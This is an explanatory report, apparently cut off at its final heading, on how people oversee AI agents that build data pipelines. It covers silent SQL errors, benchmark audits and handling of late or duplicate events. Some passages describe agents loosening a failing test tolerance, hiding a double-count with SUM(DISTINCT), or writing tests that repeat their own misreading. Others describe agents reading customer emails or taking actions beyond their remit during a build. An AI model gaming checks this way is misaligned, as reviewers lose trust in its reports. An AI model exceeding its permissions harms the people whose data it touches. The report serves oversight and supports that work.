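# Human oversight of AI agents that build data pipelines: checking generated code, data quality, design and compliance

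## Data pipelines, the agents that build them, and what there is to supervise

A data pipeline is code that takes data from sources, loads it into a store and transforms it into tables that people or programs use. A shop's sales dashboard and a bank's fraud alerts both depend on one. Data engineers have long written this code by hand, but they now give part of the work to data engineering agents. These are AI systems that take a request in ordinary language and use tools to plan, write, run and repair pipeline code. The code an agent produces is called a generated pipeline, and it keeps running after the agent has stopped, perhaps every night for years. Oversight covers what people do to direct, check, correct or stop the agent, and to decide whether its work is used.

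### How a pipeline works

Many organisations build pipelines in the order extract, load, transform (ELT). *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A connector, a ready-made copying program, pulls data from databases, files and web services. It loads the raw copy into a cloud data warehouse, such as Snowflake or Google's BigQuery, which is a database built for analysing very large tables. Queries in SQL, the standard database language, then transform the data inside the warehouse: they clean the rows, join tables and add up values. An older practice was to transform the data before loading it. Keeping the raw copy makes mistakes easier to correct, because an engineer can fix a query and run it again on the same inputs.

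The transformation is normally a chain of tables, each feeding the next. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, includes a design specification with a staging layer, where queries tidy raw customer accounts, and an intermediate layer, where they join those accounts to records of the staff who own them. The specification also fixes the grain, which is what one row of a table stands for, as "1 row per account". Grain matters because a sum over rows is right only if each row stands for what the query's author thought it did.

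One tool for building pipelines is Dataform, Google's service for transforming data in BigQuery. According to Google Cloud's introduction to the service, an engineer typically writes a file for each table, with queries that refer to other tables by name. Dataform uses those references to build a dependency tree and runs the queries in that order. (Lineage is a more detailed record of dependencies that traces each output column back to its source columns and the steps between.) Dataform also runs tests called assertions, which can check, for example, that every order id is unique. It runs them after creating the table, so when an assertion on an output table fails, the faulty table already exists. A person can start a run by hand or schedule it. Google Cloud's *BigQuery release notes* also describe a preview feature, available since 23 June 2026, that lets a pipeline start whenever a chosen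 table changes.

The code is stored in Git, a system that records every version of every file. An engineer edits a private copy in a development workspace, then pushes the changes to a branch of the shared repository. A team that connects the repository to a host such as GitHub can require a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the shared code. This review may be the last time a person reads the code before it runs unattended.

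### A retailer's request

In a simple invented example, a retailer asks an agent for a table of daily revenue and repeat customers by store. The source is a table of order events, and one store produces three events on one day.

| Event id | Time | Store | Amount | Customer email | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 2 March, 09:10 | 12 | 100 | ana@example.com | Germany |
| e2 | 2 March, 13:45 | 12 | 75 | ben@example.com | United States |
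| e3 | 2 March, 18:20 | 12 | 250 | ana@example.com | Germany |

Each row of the finished table covers one store on one day (the table's grain), so these three events should become a single row with revenue of 425. A reviewer can compare the pipeline's actual output with this figure, the reference result.

Repeat customers are harder to count because the retailer did not define "repeat". If it means a customer with two orders on the same day, the count is one, because Ana ordered twice. If it means anyone who has bought from the store before, Ben may count too, and checking that requires events from earlier months. "Revenue" is also ambiguous. Zanoli and colleagues give the example of a column described only as a "total amount", which could mean the total before tax, after tax or with shipping included. Somebody has to settle these definitions before anyone can judge whether the table is right,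 and if the retailer does not, the agent will.

### What the agent does

*DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of test tasks from engineers' production code and breaks a typical task into ten steps. The agent reads the request, identifies the input and output tables and connects to the database engine. It inspects the schemas (the names and types of the columns) and some sample rows. It then infers the transformation rules, including which columns to join on, what the timestamps mean and how to treat boundary cases. Finally, it writes the code, runs it, revises it after errors, validates the output and leaves a finished table or file. Most of these steps are fairly mechanical, but when the agent infers the rules it also chooses definitions, such as what counts as a repeat customer.

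The best-documented commercial case is Google's Data Engineering Agent for BigQuery. Bezold and Chandra (2025) introduced it in *Exploring The Data Engineering Agent* in November 2025, and it became generally available on 22 April 2026. The sample prompts in Google Cloud's *Use the Data Engineering Agent to build and modify data pipelines* include a request for a daily sales report from a table of ordered items, which is almost the same as the retailer's request. The agent uses the schema and data samples to determine how to group the rows, so it also infers the grain.

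The agent can draft a plan before it writes any code. According to Google Cloud's *Data Engineering Agent overview*, a plan generally contains the objective, the steps, the files the agent intends to modify, any proposed cleaning or optimisation, and the agent's assumptions. For the retailer, the assumptions are the most useful part, because a store manager can correct a line such as "repeat customer means two orders on the same day" in ten seconds. If the user asks to approve the plan first, the plan serves as an approval gate, a point at which a change cannot proceed until a named person accepts it.

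The approval step is optional, though. The agent produces a plan when the user requests one, and may also do so when the prompt is too ambiguous. A user can also approve the plan in advance, in the same message that requests it. Google Cloud recommends this in some cases, saying that planning makes the agent break the task down and often improves the outcome. That may well be true, but a plan written to help the agent doesn't show that a person has read it.

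Next the agent writes code into Dataform. In the BigQuery pipelines interface, it proposes a draft that the user clicks a button to apply, while in Dataform's own interface it edits the workspace files directly. Even then, the shared code doesn't change until someone pushes the edits, because a workspace is only an editable copy.

The agent then compiles the code and fixes any compilation errors itself. If the user wants assertions, it infers reasonable ones from the schema and samples, and the user can add others. Inferred assertions may miss errors when the same agent wrote the query from the same evidence. For example, an assertion that revenue is never negative would pass whether the figure for store 12 was 850 or 425, and an agent that has misread a column may repeat the mistake in the assertion.

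Google Cloud says its agent "cannot execute pipelines", and the user must review them and then run or schedule them. When a scheduled run fails, the user can click to have the agent investigate, then read its report and prompt it to repair the code. A person therefore has to act before the agent's code runs, but can start the run without having read the query.

### Why code that compiles may still be wrong

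When Dataform compiles the engineer's files, it turns them into plain SQL, works out the order of the tables and checks for errors such as a reference to a missing table or two tables that depend on each other. This happens in a sealed environment, and the same code always gives the same SQL. Compilation does not use the three orders of 2 March.

Suppose the agent joins the order events to the retailer's customer table to recognise repeat customers, and Ana has two rows there, one for her old address and one for her new one. The join matches each of her orders twice, so revenue becomes 100 + 100 + 250 + 250 + 75 = 775. Or suppose Ben checked out as a guest and has no row. An inner join, which keeps only rows with a match on both sides, drops his order, and revenue falls to 350. Both versions compile, run and fill the revenue column with a plausible number. Engineers call this a silent failure,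 meaning a wrong result without any error or alert.

Mistakes of this sort are common in code that agents have written. Zanoli and colleagues audited an agent that loaded the source data in 96 of 100 tasks but got only about a third of the required tables right, even after they corrected the benchmark. They examined 660 columns that did not match the expected answer. In 221, the SQL was valid but its logic was flawed, and in 157 the agent had chosen the wrong type of join. They attributed 218 mismatches to the benchmark's rigid scoring, vague descriptions or wrong answers. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, so the counts are better evidence of the kinds of mistake to look for than of how often a current agent makes them.

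Other researchers make a similar distinction. *Data Agents* (2026) separates syntactic errors, such as an invalid operator or a badly formed parameter, from semantic or logical ones, and identifies verifying that the generated pipeline is correct as the critical challenge. Meng and colleagues score an agent's output on five aspects: whether the program runs, the structure of the table, the rows, the numbers and the category labels. Google Cloud advises teams that evaluate its agent to check that the code compiles and runs, and to check separately for flaws in the logic.

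When a colleague writes a pipeline carelessly, it often fails to compile at the first attempt, which warns the reviewer to check the rest more closely. An agent that repairs its own compilation errors removes that warning before anyone opens the code. The reviewer sees tidy code, and any remaining faults are disproportionately ones that raise no error.

### The pipeline, the building and the running

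The generated pipeline is the obvious thing to supervise because it is fixed code that a reviewer can read, run on known data and send back. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tests agents on the pipelines they produce, verifying "what an agent left behind rather than what it did". Kothari points out that an agent can behave correctly throughout and still leave a pipeline that corrupts the data on its second run.

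Conversely, an agent with credentials to live data can misuse them while building a flawless pipeline, so its conduct during the build is a separate matter for supervision. When a user asks Google's agent to clean up raw data, it first samples up to 1,000,000 records from each table and runs queries over the sample to profile it. Google Cloud states that the agent uses such data only as context during the conversation and never for training. Still, a sample of the retailer's order events contains customers' email addresses. If the retailer's rules forbid the agent from reading them, the breach happens before the pull request opens, and the proposed code may not reveal it. A reviewer would have to check the log of the agent's queries to find the breach, or someone would have to restrict the agent's access beforehand to prevent it.

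How much an agent can do while building a pipeline depends on the product and the permissions that come with it. Google's own agent cannot execute pipelines, but that restriction does not cover other coding agents. On 9 July 2026 Google Cloud released a preview extension that lets coding agents in programming editors manage pipelines and run queries in BigQuery. On 20 August it released a preview tool that lets AI agents schedule and manage BigQuery jobs. If an engineer gives a general coding agent these tools and sufficient permissions, the agent can go straight from writing code to running it.

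A pipeline can also have broader permissions than the agent that built it. Each Dataform repository has a service account attached, which is a non-human account with its own permissions. Google Cloud's introduction to Dataform includes a sample file that creates a table and then grants a group of users permission to read it. An agent that cannot change anyone's access can therefore write a pipeline that changes it on the first run, using the service account's permissions. The log of the agent's actions would look harmless, and only someone who read the code would notice the change.

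Some agents also operate the pipeline after release. IBM's *What is agentic AI data engineering?* describes agents that monitor pipelines for anomalies and, when a nightly job fails, retry it, add computing power and adjust the flow logic without human intervention. IBM also warns that such an agent might, without being told to, reprocess massive volumes of data during business hours. Rerunning a pipeline over past data to fill gaps or correct errors, known as a backfill, is routine, but a person normally chooses when to do it. With an operating agent, the code that runs may also differ from the code a reviewer approved.

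The rest of this report focuses on generated pipelines and the conduct of the agents that build them. It discusses agents that operate pipelines only where they are relevant to either subject.

### Four questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who opens the retailer's pull request has to determine whether the data are correct, whether they stay correct on later runs, whether the design fits the platform the pipeline joins, and whether the pipeline uses the data lawfully.

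If the reviewer runs the code on the three orders and gets 425, the pipeline has passed a snapshot test, which is a single run on a fixed copy of the data, compared against the reference result. But source systems sometimes deliver the same event twice, and, as Kothari observes, a request for daily revenue does not include that detail. If the code adds whatever arrives to the day's total, a second delivery of e1 the next morning turns 425 into 525. An idempotent pipeline would still give 425, however often the same data passed through it. The snapshot test cannot show the reviewer which kind of pipeline the agent has written, because it runs the code only once.

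A pipeline that handles repeated deliveries correctly may still be badly designed. For example, it may reread five years of orders every night to update one day, or rebuild a revenue table that the finance team already maintains under another name. These are faults of architecture fitness, which is how well a design suits its platform in cost, dependencies, reuse, ownership and behaviour under failure. Comparing outputs will not expose them, because the outputs are correct, so the reviewer has to know what else is on the platform.

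A well-designed pipeline can still break data governance rules, which are the laws, contracts and internal policies that determine who may use which data, for what purpose, where and for how long. Suppose the agent keeps a column of customer email addresses in the finished table, where it is useful for checking the repeat count. Every store manager who can open the table can then read those addresses. The extra column does not change the revenue figure of 425, so checking revenue on any night would not reveal the problem.

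A repair that addresses one question can also change the answer to another. If told to remove the emails, the agent might replace each one with a random code that changes on every run. The count of customers who ordered twice on 2 March is still one. But if the retailer meant customers who return on a later day, Ana will have a new code by then, and the pipeline will count her as a new customer.

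## Checking that the data are right

Data engineers usually check data on six dimensions: completeness, uniqueness, validity, consistency, accuracy and timeliness. Lists vary a little between companies, but most include these six. Engineers can test the retailer's table of daily revenue and repeat customers for each one.

| Dimension | Meaning | Test on the retailer's table |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | No revenue figure is empty, and every open store has a row |
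| Uniqueness | Each thing appears once | No two rows share a store and a date |
| Validity | Values have the right type, format and range | Revenue is a number between 0 and 50,000 |
| Consistency | Figures about the same thing agree | A store's revenue equals the sum of its order events for that day |
| Accuracy | Values match what happened in the world | A sample of orders matches the bank's payment records |
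| Timeliness | Data are recent enough for their purpose | The newest order event is less than a day old when the pipeline starts |

Most tests for completeness, uniqueness and validity need only the finished table and a few fixed rules. They take little effort, and an agent can infer many of them from the schema. Testing consistency requires a second set of figures, and testing accuracy requires evidence from outside the data. For example, if a cashier typed 250 when the customer paid 25, no query on the order events will reveal the error. Someone reviewing pipeline code can do little about such errors, and in practice checks whether the pipeline has transferred the events correctly into the table.

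### One order counted twice

A faulty join like the one that inflated revenue to 775 can pass all the quick tests. Suppose this time that Ben has two rows in the customer table, because he registered once on the website and once in the shop, while Ana has one. A join by email address matches his single order to both rows.

| Event | Matching customer row | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Ana | 100 |
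| e2 | Ben, website | 75 |
| e2 | Ben, shop | 75 |
| e3 | Ana | 250 |

The amounts now add up to 500 instead of 425. The query then groups the rows by store and date, which combines all four into one row for store 12 on 2 March. No other row has that store and date, so the uniqueness test passes. The revenue figure is not empty, and 500 is a normal daily total, so the missing-value and range tests also pass.

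The consistency test correctly fails. A program that adds up the order events for store 12 on 2 March gets 425 because it doesn't use the customer table. The difference of 75 is also a clue because it equals one order.

The duplicate also makes the repeat-customer column wrong. If the query counts the joined rows for each email address and treats anyone with two or more as a repeat customer, it counts Ben as one, and the table shows two repeat customers instead of one. Comparing revenue with the source doesn't test this column.

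A hasty repair can hide the fault. An agent told that revenue is too high might replace `SUM(amount)` with `SUM(DISTINCT amount)`, which adds each different amount only once. For these orders that gives 100 + 75 + 250 = 425, and the consistency test passes. But the first time two customers each spend 75 on the same day, the pipeline will leave one of their orders out of the total, and if the reviewer ran the test only once, nobody will notice. It would be safer to calculate revenue before joining anything, or to reduce the customer table to one row per email address first. A uniqueness test on the customer table, rather than on the finished one, would have exposed Ben's two rows before the join.

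Matching totals in the table and the source are good evidence that the pipeline neither lost nor duplicated an order, but they don't show that it added up the right amounts. If the manager wants revenue before tax and the amounts include tax, both totals will still be 425. To catch this kind of error, the reviewer needs a reference result from someone who knows what the manager meant.

### Where the reference result comes from

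The manager can work out three orders by hand. A production pipeline may have hundreds of columns. To check that many, somebody has to write a second query or take the figures from an older report, and either may be wrong. People who build benchmarks for agents face the same problem on a larger scale, because they need a correct answer for every column they score.

Jin, Zhu and Kang (2025), in *ELT-Bench*, asked agents to build 100 complete pipelines, with 835 source tables and 203 output tables. The researchers took 78 of their databases from an existing collection of plain-English questions paired with SQL queries. They turned each question about one thing, such as a particular director's best-rated film, into a column that answers it for every director. They checked the existing queries, corrected them or wrote new ones, and ran every pipeline by hand. For each output table, they wrote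 about ten more queries, ran them on both the source and the output, and investigated any difference. Each pipeline took them three to five hours.

That is probably more care than most pull requests get, and errors still remained. One of the paper's illustrations describes a column that marks directors with "at least 10 movies" in a certain period, but the query beneath it tests for more than 10. A director with exactly ten films therefore gets a 0 instead of the 1 that the description implies.

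Jin and colleagues scored the loading stage by comparing the number of rows in the warehouse with the number in the source. This exposed an agent that had started the same copying job repeatedly in 12 tasks, which multiplies the rows. However, a row count does not check the values. For the transformation stage, they required the agent's result to match every column of the reference result. They allowed extra columns because these "do not affect functionality", so leaving customers' email addresses in a table would not lower an agent's score.

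In the first results, from April 2025, the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loaded the data correctly in 57% of the pipelines but got only 3.9% of the output tables right. In March 2026, Zanoli and colleagues retested another agent from that study, SWE-Agent, changing only its language model. They then audited the benchmark, corrected it and scored the agent again.

| Model in SWE-Agent | Benchmark | Pipelines loaded correctly | Output tables right |
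|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 37% | 1% (2 of 203) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 96% | 22.66% (46 of 203) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Corrected | 96% | 32.51% (66 of 203) |

The last two rows show the same model and agent, but 20 more tables passed in the last row because the marking had changed. A less rigid scoring script added 15 tables on its own. In one case, the agent had calculated a country's growth rate as 0.0441, while the reference result was 4.41. The agent had given fractions instead of percentages for all 178 countries with a figure, and the original script marked every one wrong. Zanoli and colleagues also removed 30 of the 2,494 columns because they could not derive the reference values from any reasonable reading of the request.

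Of the 81 tasks in which the agent produced tables but failed, 67 (82.7%) contained at least one benchmark error, but the benchmark accounted for only 218 of the 660 mismatched columns (33.0%). The percentages differ because a failed task had about eight mismatched columns on average, and a single column with a benchmark error was enough to include the task in the 82.7%. The agent had also made mistakes in 55 of those 67 tasks, so only 12 failed purely because of the benchmark. Even on the corrected benchmark, the agent got 137 of 203 tables wrong, although the 82.7% figure alone could suggest that it was mostly right.

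The true number could be even higher, because Zanoli and colleagues examined only the columns that did not match. If a wrong query happened to match a wrong reference result, the column counted as correct.

The agent made several kinds of mistake repeatedly. It asked for a single top row when several rows tied for first place, replaced missing values with zero, or assumed a spelling without looking at the data. An agent that filters for "USA" when the column contains "United States" would drop Ben's order without raising an error. Zanoli and colleagues recommend sampling the actual values before writing a query, and checking whether a join has unexpectedly changed the number of rows. In the retailer's case, comparing the three input events with the four output rows would have revealed the fault.

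### Auditing the reference result with an AI

The audit is itself an example of people supervising an AI's work on data. Zanoli and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the request, the source tables, the agent's query and the reference result for each failed task. For every mismatched column, the model proposed a cause, wrote an alternative query and ran it on the source data, repeating this to try to match the reference result. It matched the result for 630 of the 660 columns. One data engineer then inspected all the reports, sorted the mismatches into categories and found no core diagnosis that needed correcting.

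Running the queries was useful because if a query reproduces the reference result row for row, the reviewer knows that the values can be derived from the source, and can see how that query differs from the agent's. But a match doesn't establish that the reference result is correct. For example, one column was meant to mark posts by "the most influential user" of a website. The reference result marked posts by two users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked about 306th, and ignored users with scores above 87,000. A query that selects users with a reputation of 995 reproduces that result perfectly. Zanoli and colleagues still classed it as wrong, based on their own judgement that no sensible reader would understand "most influential" that way.

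The engineer's record of zero corrections is harder to interpret. All the diagnoses may have been sound, or one person reading hundreds of fluent reports may have missed some that were not. If someone had added a few deliberately false reports, the engineer's success at finding them would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

Three annotators also classified a random sample of 50 columns. They agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, and 79.3% of the time on the exact category out of 14. The annotators worked only from the AI's reports and a set of written instructions, so their high agreement is evidence that different people sort the same reports in much the same way, but it cannot show that the reports are true. If a report left out a plausible reading of the request, all three could miss it and agree on the wrong answer.

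In the most informative check, three engineers wrote their own queries for the 30 columns that the model could not reproduce. They worked from the request and the source data, without seeing the reference result or the replacement values the AI had proposed. On average, two engineers agreed on 57.8% of the columns, while the AI's values matched an individual engineer's on only 36.7%. For six columns, the three engineers got three different results. These results supported the AI's diagnosis that the reference values were unreliable, but not its proposed repairs, so Zanoli and colleagues deleted the columns instead of adopting the new values. These were the hardest columns in the benchmark, and engineers would presumably agree more often on the other 630.

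Another blind comparison tested the revised scoring script. Engineers judged whether pairs of columns meant the same thing, without knowing what either script had decided. They agreed with the revised script on all 20 sampled columns that the original had marked wrong and the revised script marked right. The paper gives conflicting results for 15 columns that both scripts had rejected. It states that the engineers considered seven of them equivalent, but also that neither script agreed with the engineers on any of the 15. If seven is correct, some of the mismatches that still count against the agent are probably not mistakes.

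### Requests with more than one right answer

When three competent engineers write three different queries for the same column, the cause is often an ambiguous request. Another column in the benchmark was described as the number of matches a football team won "in the 2010 season". Football seasons run across two calendar years, and the agent chose 2009/2010. The reference result used 2010/2011, so the two agreed for only about 40% of the teams. A reviewer can work out from the data which season the benchmark's builders meant, but not which one a user would want.

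Zanoli and colleagues left 32 ambiguous columns in the corrected benchmark, arguing that an agent should be able to handle unclear requirements. That is a reasonable description of the job, but scoring agents on these columns rewards lucky guesses. An agent that recognises the ambiguity has nobody to ask and gets no credit for noticing it.

At work, an agent can usually ask somebody when it needs to. *kRAIG* (Siva, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks the user clarifying questions before it builds a pipeline. On eight tasks from Jin and colleagues' benchmark, it scored 75% on loading and 25% on transformation. The strongest rival, an existing agent whose instructions kRAIG's developers had adapted, scored 75% and 12.5%. With so few tasks, the difference in transformation may be a single success, and the developers ran the test themselves.

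The type of question also matters. Siva and colleagues credit much of the improvement to questions about technical set-up, such as whether a database runs locally or as a managed service. They also report that in complex cases the agent may fail to detect that something is missing and carry on. A missing connection setting stops the pipeline, so the agent eventually finds the problem. But an agent can pick one meaning of "repeat" and finish the table without detecting that the word is ambiguous.

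The retailer can avoid some of this by attaching a small worked example to the request, showing the three orders of 2 March with revenue of 425 and one repeat customer, Ana. This gives the reviewer a reference result that did not come from the agent, but it may not settle which definition of a repeat customer to use. If Ana had also shopped at the store in February, she would count as one under either definition. The manager would need to add a customer who ordered twice on her first day, and another who came back a week later.

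### Tests that the agent writes

An agent that misreads a definition can repeat the mistake in its tests, just as it can with a misread column. Suppose the manager uses "repeat customers" to mean customers who return on a later day, but the agent takes "repeat" to mean two orders on one day. It writes the query that way, then writes a test that feeds in Ana's two orders and expects a count of one. The test passes, but if Ana had never visited the store before 2 March, the correct count by the manager's definition is zero. The test would still catch a slip in the code.

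A test may also compare revenue at the wrong point in the pipeline. If the agent checks the final revenue against the joined data instead of the original order events, both totals are 500 and the test passes. The agent may also loosen a failing test. Since 500 is 17.6% above 425, raising the permitted difference to 20% makes the test pass. A reviewer can spot either problem in the pull request, but only by reading the tests as closely as the query.

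It is hard to say how often agents do this when they build pipelines. Jin and colleagues score the tables that an agent produces, and Meng and colleagues also score how it did the work, but neither group scores the tests that the agent leaves in the repository. Some automatic checks avoid the problem because they involve no interpretation. For example, the agent that Siva and colleagues built usually adds a check that compares the number of rows extracted with the number inserted. This check would catch a load that ran twice, but not a wrong definition of "repeat".

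Meng and colleagues used a stricter method to build the tests for their benchmark. They treated the output of the engineers' production code as the reference result. A language model inferred the request from the code and invented input tables for it. Human experts then altered the code so that it still ran but did something different. If both versions gave the same output, the test data were too weak, and the model had to revise them. The scoring script also had to give the original code full marks and the altered version less.

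A reviewer can use the same idea. For the three orders of 2 March, a query that adds every amount and one that adds each different amount only once both give 425, so these orders can't reveal the error. With a fourth order of 75 from a new customer, the correct query gives 500 and the faulty one still gives 425. However, the method finds only the kinds of error that somebody thought to introduce. Meng and colleagues also derived their requests from existing code, so any mistake in that code may have become part of the request. The retailer starts with a request and has no trusted code.

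Another option is to have a second AI judge the work. Meng and colleagues had two models read the output of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 and mark it against the same criteria as the scoring scripts, which run the code. The scripts gave an average of 74.3 out of 100, while the two judges gave 82.1 and 84.4. The gap was wider on whether the agent had checked its own results. The scripts awarded 42.4% of those marks and the judges more than 80%, because the judges gave credit for checks that the agent had only described. The judges did particularly badly on code that processes a continuous stream of events. They gave 0.17 out of 1 to a task that the scripts scored at 0.92, and at least 0.90 to two tasks that the scripts scored at 0.17. An AI reviewer that can run the code might do much better, but this experiment didn't test one.

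### How often recent agents get the data wrong

In a study published in July 2026, Meng and colleagues gave 100 tasks to 16 models running in the same agent software. GPT 5.5 scored highest, with 74.9 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 74.3. The weakest model scored 60.3. For most tasks, 70% of the score depends on the output and 30% on conduct, such as inspecting the data first and avoiding needless retries, so a score of 74.9 does not mean that three quarters of the tables were right. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

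The failures are more useful to a reviewer than the averages. Of 1,600 runs, 292 scored below 50. In 102 of those, the program finished without reporting an error but wrote an incorrect table. So at least 6% of all runs ended in a serious silent failure. The total share of silent failures is probably higher, since a run with a smaller unnoticed error could still score above 50.

Results also varied when an agent repeated a task. Meng and colleagues ran four of the models three times on each task. Tencent's Hy3 solved 75.5% of the tasks in at least one attempt but only 49.0% in all three. The difference between these two rates was about eight percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent of the four. An agent that wrote a correct revenue query last month may therefore write a wrong one from the same request today, so the reviewer has to check each new pipeline.

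The number of steps an agent takes and the share that fail are also poor guides to whether its output is correct. Across the 16 models, Meng and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of actions an agent took and its score. In *AgenticDataBench*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of agent software and language model. Only 59.5% of the steps taken by the best-scoring combination succeeded, compared with 88% or more for each of the others.

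Sun and colleagues tested agents on data science tasks, such as assessing loans or analysing sports results, so the scores apply only indirectly to pipelines. They took 102 tasks from the work of the Chinese fintech company Ant Group and generated another 242 from public datasets, with experts writing the solutions. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex software running the Kimi-K2.5 model, scored 48.8%. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 46.7% in one agent program and 31.6% in another, so a retailer cannot choose a product by its model alone.

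They also broke each task into skills. Aligning and merging data, the operation that counted Ben's order twice, was among the weakest across all the agents. In the tasks on social networks, checking the result of a merge was one of the two lowest-scoring skills. Sun and colleagues had language models assign these scores using the correct solutions, but AI judges proved unreliable in Meng and colleagues' experiment. The ranking is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it fits the large share of wrong joins that Zanoli and colleagues found by comparing actual output.

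## Checking that the pipeline stays right when data arrive late or twice

A reviewer who has run the retailer's pipeline and got 425 knows that it handles one complete copy of the orders of 2 March. In production, it will run every night on whatever has arrived since the night before and update an existing table. Engineers call this an incremental pipeline and use it mainly for speed. *On the limits of incrementality*, a post on the forum of dbt, a tool for writing SQL transformations, describes incremental runs that took 20 seconds where a full rebuild took 1,500. But each run starts from what earlier runs left behind, so an order that arrives at the wrong time or more than once can leave a lasting error in the table.

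### Why orders arrive late, twice or out of order

Most duplicates are a side effect of precautions against losing data. Suppose a till sends e3 over the network and gets no reply. Either the order or the reply was lost, and the till cannot detect which. It sends the order again, so the retailer may now have two copies.

The documentation for Apache Kafka, a system for passing events between programs, explains that the same thing can happen at the receiving end. A program reads some events, processes them and then saves its position in the log. If it crashes before saving, its replacement starts from the last saved position and processes the same events again. Saving the position first would prevent these repeats, but a crash could then cause the replacement to skip unprocessed events. By default, Kafka guarantees that each event arrives at least once, so repeats are possible. It can provide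 exactly-once processing between its own logs, but extending this to an outside system, such as the retailer's warehouse, generally requires support from that system.

Online shops have a similar problem. Shopify's *Verify webhook deliveries* describes the automatic messages, called webhooks, that the company sends to tell other programs about events. If the receiver does not reply within five seconds, Shopify treats the delivery as failed and retries up to eight times over the next four hours. A receiver that stores an order but takes six seconds to reply will therefore get the same order again.

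Shopify gives each delivery an id that the receiver can use to recognise a repeat. But if the retailer has two subscriptions to the same kind of event, Shopify sends two deliveries with different delivery ids and the same event id. A pipeline that removes duplicates by delivery id would count the order twice. Removing them by customer and amount would be worse, because it would delete genuine orders whenever someone bought the same thing twice. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the pipeline removes duplicates and which id it uses to do so.

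Orders can also arrive late. A store that loses its connection on 2 March may upload that day's orders on 4 March. *One SQL to Rule Them All* (2019) distinguishes event time, when something happened, from processing time, when the system handled it, and argues that correct results depend on using event time. The late orders belong in the row for 2 March, even though the pipeline receives them on 4 March.

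A common way of finding new orders can easily miss late ones. The documentation for dbt suggests processing only the rows that are newer than the latest timestamp in the finished table. If e1, from 09:10, arrives after the pipeline has processed e3, from 18:20, this filter skips e1. Revenue stays at 325, and every later run will skip e1 too.

The order of arrival matters most when one event amends another. If a cashier corrects e3 from 250 to 25 and the correction arrives before the original, a pipeline that keeps the latest arrival will store 250. It should instead compare when the cashier made the two entries and keep the later one.

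Systems that process events continuously often use a watermark, an estimate of the time up to which the data are complete. According to *Aion* (2020), a system may drop an event that arrives after its period has closed, or add it to the result already calculated. Dropping late orders may suit a retailer that closes its books after three days, but the retailer should choose this deliberately.

Crashes and backfills combine these problems. A run that crashes halfway may already have updated some tables, so a retry repeats part of the work. A backfill reprocesses orders that the pipeline has already counted and can add others that it missed. Engineers normally handle all this without being told, so requests seldom mention it, and an agent has to handle it without being told too.

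### Three ways to update the same total

A pipeline should be idempotent, so that repeated data do not change the result, but that isn't quite enough. Suppose e1 and e2 arrive on the night of 2 March, e3 arrives a night late, and a second copy of e1 turns up on 4 March. Three plausible pipelines would report these revenue figures for 2 March:

| Night | Arrivals | Add new orders to the total | Replace the day's total | Recalculate from stored orders |
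|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | e1, e2 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 3 March | e3 | 425 | 250 | 425 |
| 4 March | e1 again | 525 | 100 | 425 |

The pipeline that adds new orders to the total handles the late order correctly but counts the repeated one again. The pipeline that replaces the day's total is idempotent in a narrow sense, because running it twice on the same batch gives the same total as running it once. But it is correct only if each batch contains all of the day's orders. If a late order arrives by itself, its amount replaces the total of the earlier orders.

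Only the last pipeline ends with the right figure. It keeps every order in a history table, ignores any event whose id is already there, and recalculates revenue from the stored orders. This takes more storage, and keeping a full history can conflict with a duty to erase customers' data. All three pipelines would give 425 if the three orders arrived together in one batch, so they would all pass a snapshot test.

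The repeat-customer column is harder to correct than the revenue column. When a late order arrives, a pipeline can add its amount to the day's total, but it can't update the number of repeat customers without a record of who has already bought something. *Aion* makes a similar point about percentiles, which a system can't recalculate unless it has kept all the old data.

A late order may also change another day's row. Suppose a "repeat" customer is one who has bought before, and Ben buys again on 3 March while his 2 March order, e2, is still missing. The pipeline counts him as a new customer on 3 March. When e2 arrives, the pipeline has to correct the rows for both days.

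### A condition that covers every kind of delivery

In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari reduces these cases to one condition:

`final state(pipeline, schedule) = recomputation(complete log)`

The complete log contains every distinct event. A schedule is one way of delivering those events. It specifies the number of batches, which events arrive late, repeated or out of order, and whether there is a crash partway through. The pipeline runs once for each batch, and after the last run its table must match a single calculation from the complete log. For revenue on 2 March, that calculation gives 425 under every schedule, because the schedule does not affect what customers bought.

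This makes a failure easy to interpret. If a pipeline gives 425 under one schedule and 525 under another, the cause must be the way it handles deliveries. Kothari calculates the right-hand side with separate code, so a faulty pipeline's output is not checked against itself. The test also records a wrong table and a crash as different outcomes instead of counting both simply as failures.

### A safeguard with a gap

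Even a pipeline that stores every order and checks for duplicates can break the condition. Suppose the agent writes this step:

```sql
INSERT INTO order_history
SELECT * FROM new_orders
WHERE event_id NOT IN
  (SELECT event_id FROM order_history);
```

If e3 arrives on Monday and again on Tuesday, the query finds it in the history on Tuesday and leaves it out. But if both copies arrive in Monday's batch, the database inserts both, because it compares each copy with the history as it stood before the insertion began. Revenue becomes 100 + 75 + 250 + 250 = 675, which is 59% too high, and the database reports no error. To prevent this, the agent should reduce the batch to one row per event id before comparing it with the history.

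Kothari found this fault in a pipeline that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote. The pipeline gave 425 when the events arrived once or when a duplicate came in a later batch, but 675 when the duplicate came in the same batch. A reviewer who tested only a duplicate in a later batch would have approved the pipeline.

SQL's `MERGE` command, which updates matching rows and inserts new ones, can produce the same fault. According to Snowflake's *MERGE* documentation, if a batch contains two copies of a row that the target table lacks, the command inserts both. If the row is already there and both copies would update it, Snowflake raises an error by default. A pipeline on Snowflake can therefore load a pair of duplicates without warning one night and fail when the same pair arrives the next night. Apache's *MERGE INTO* describes a similar error when several incoming rows match one existing row.

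### How often agents leave these faults behind

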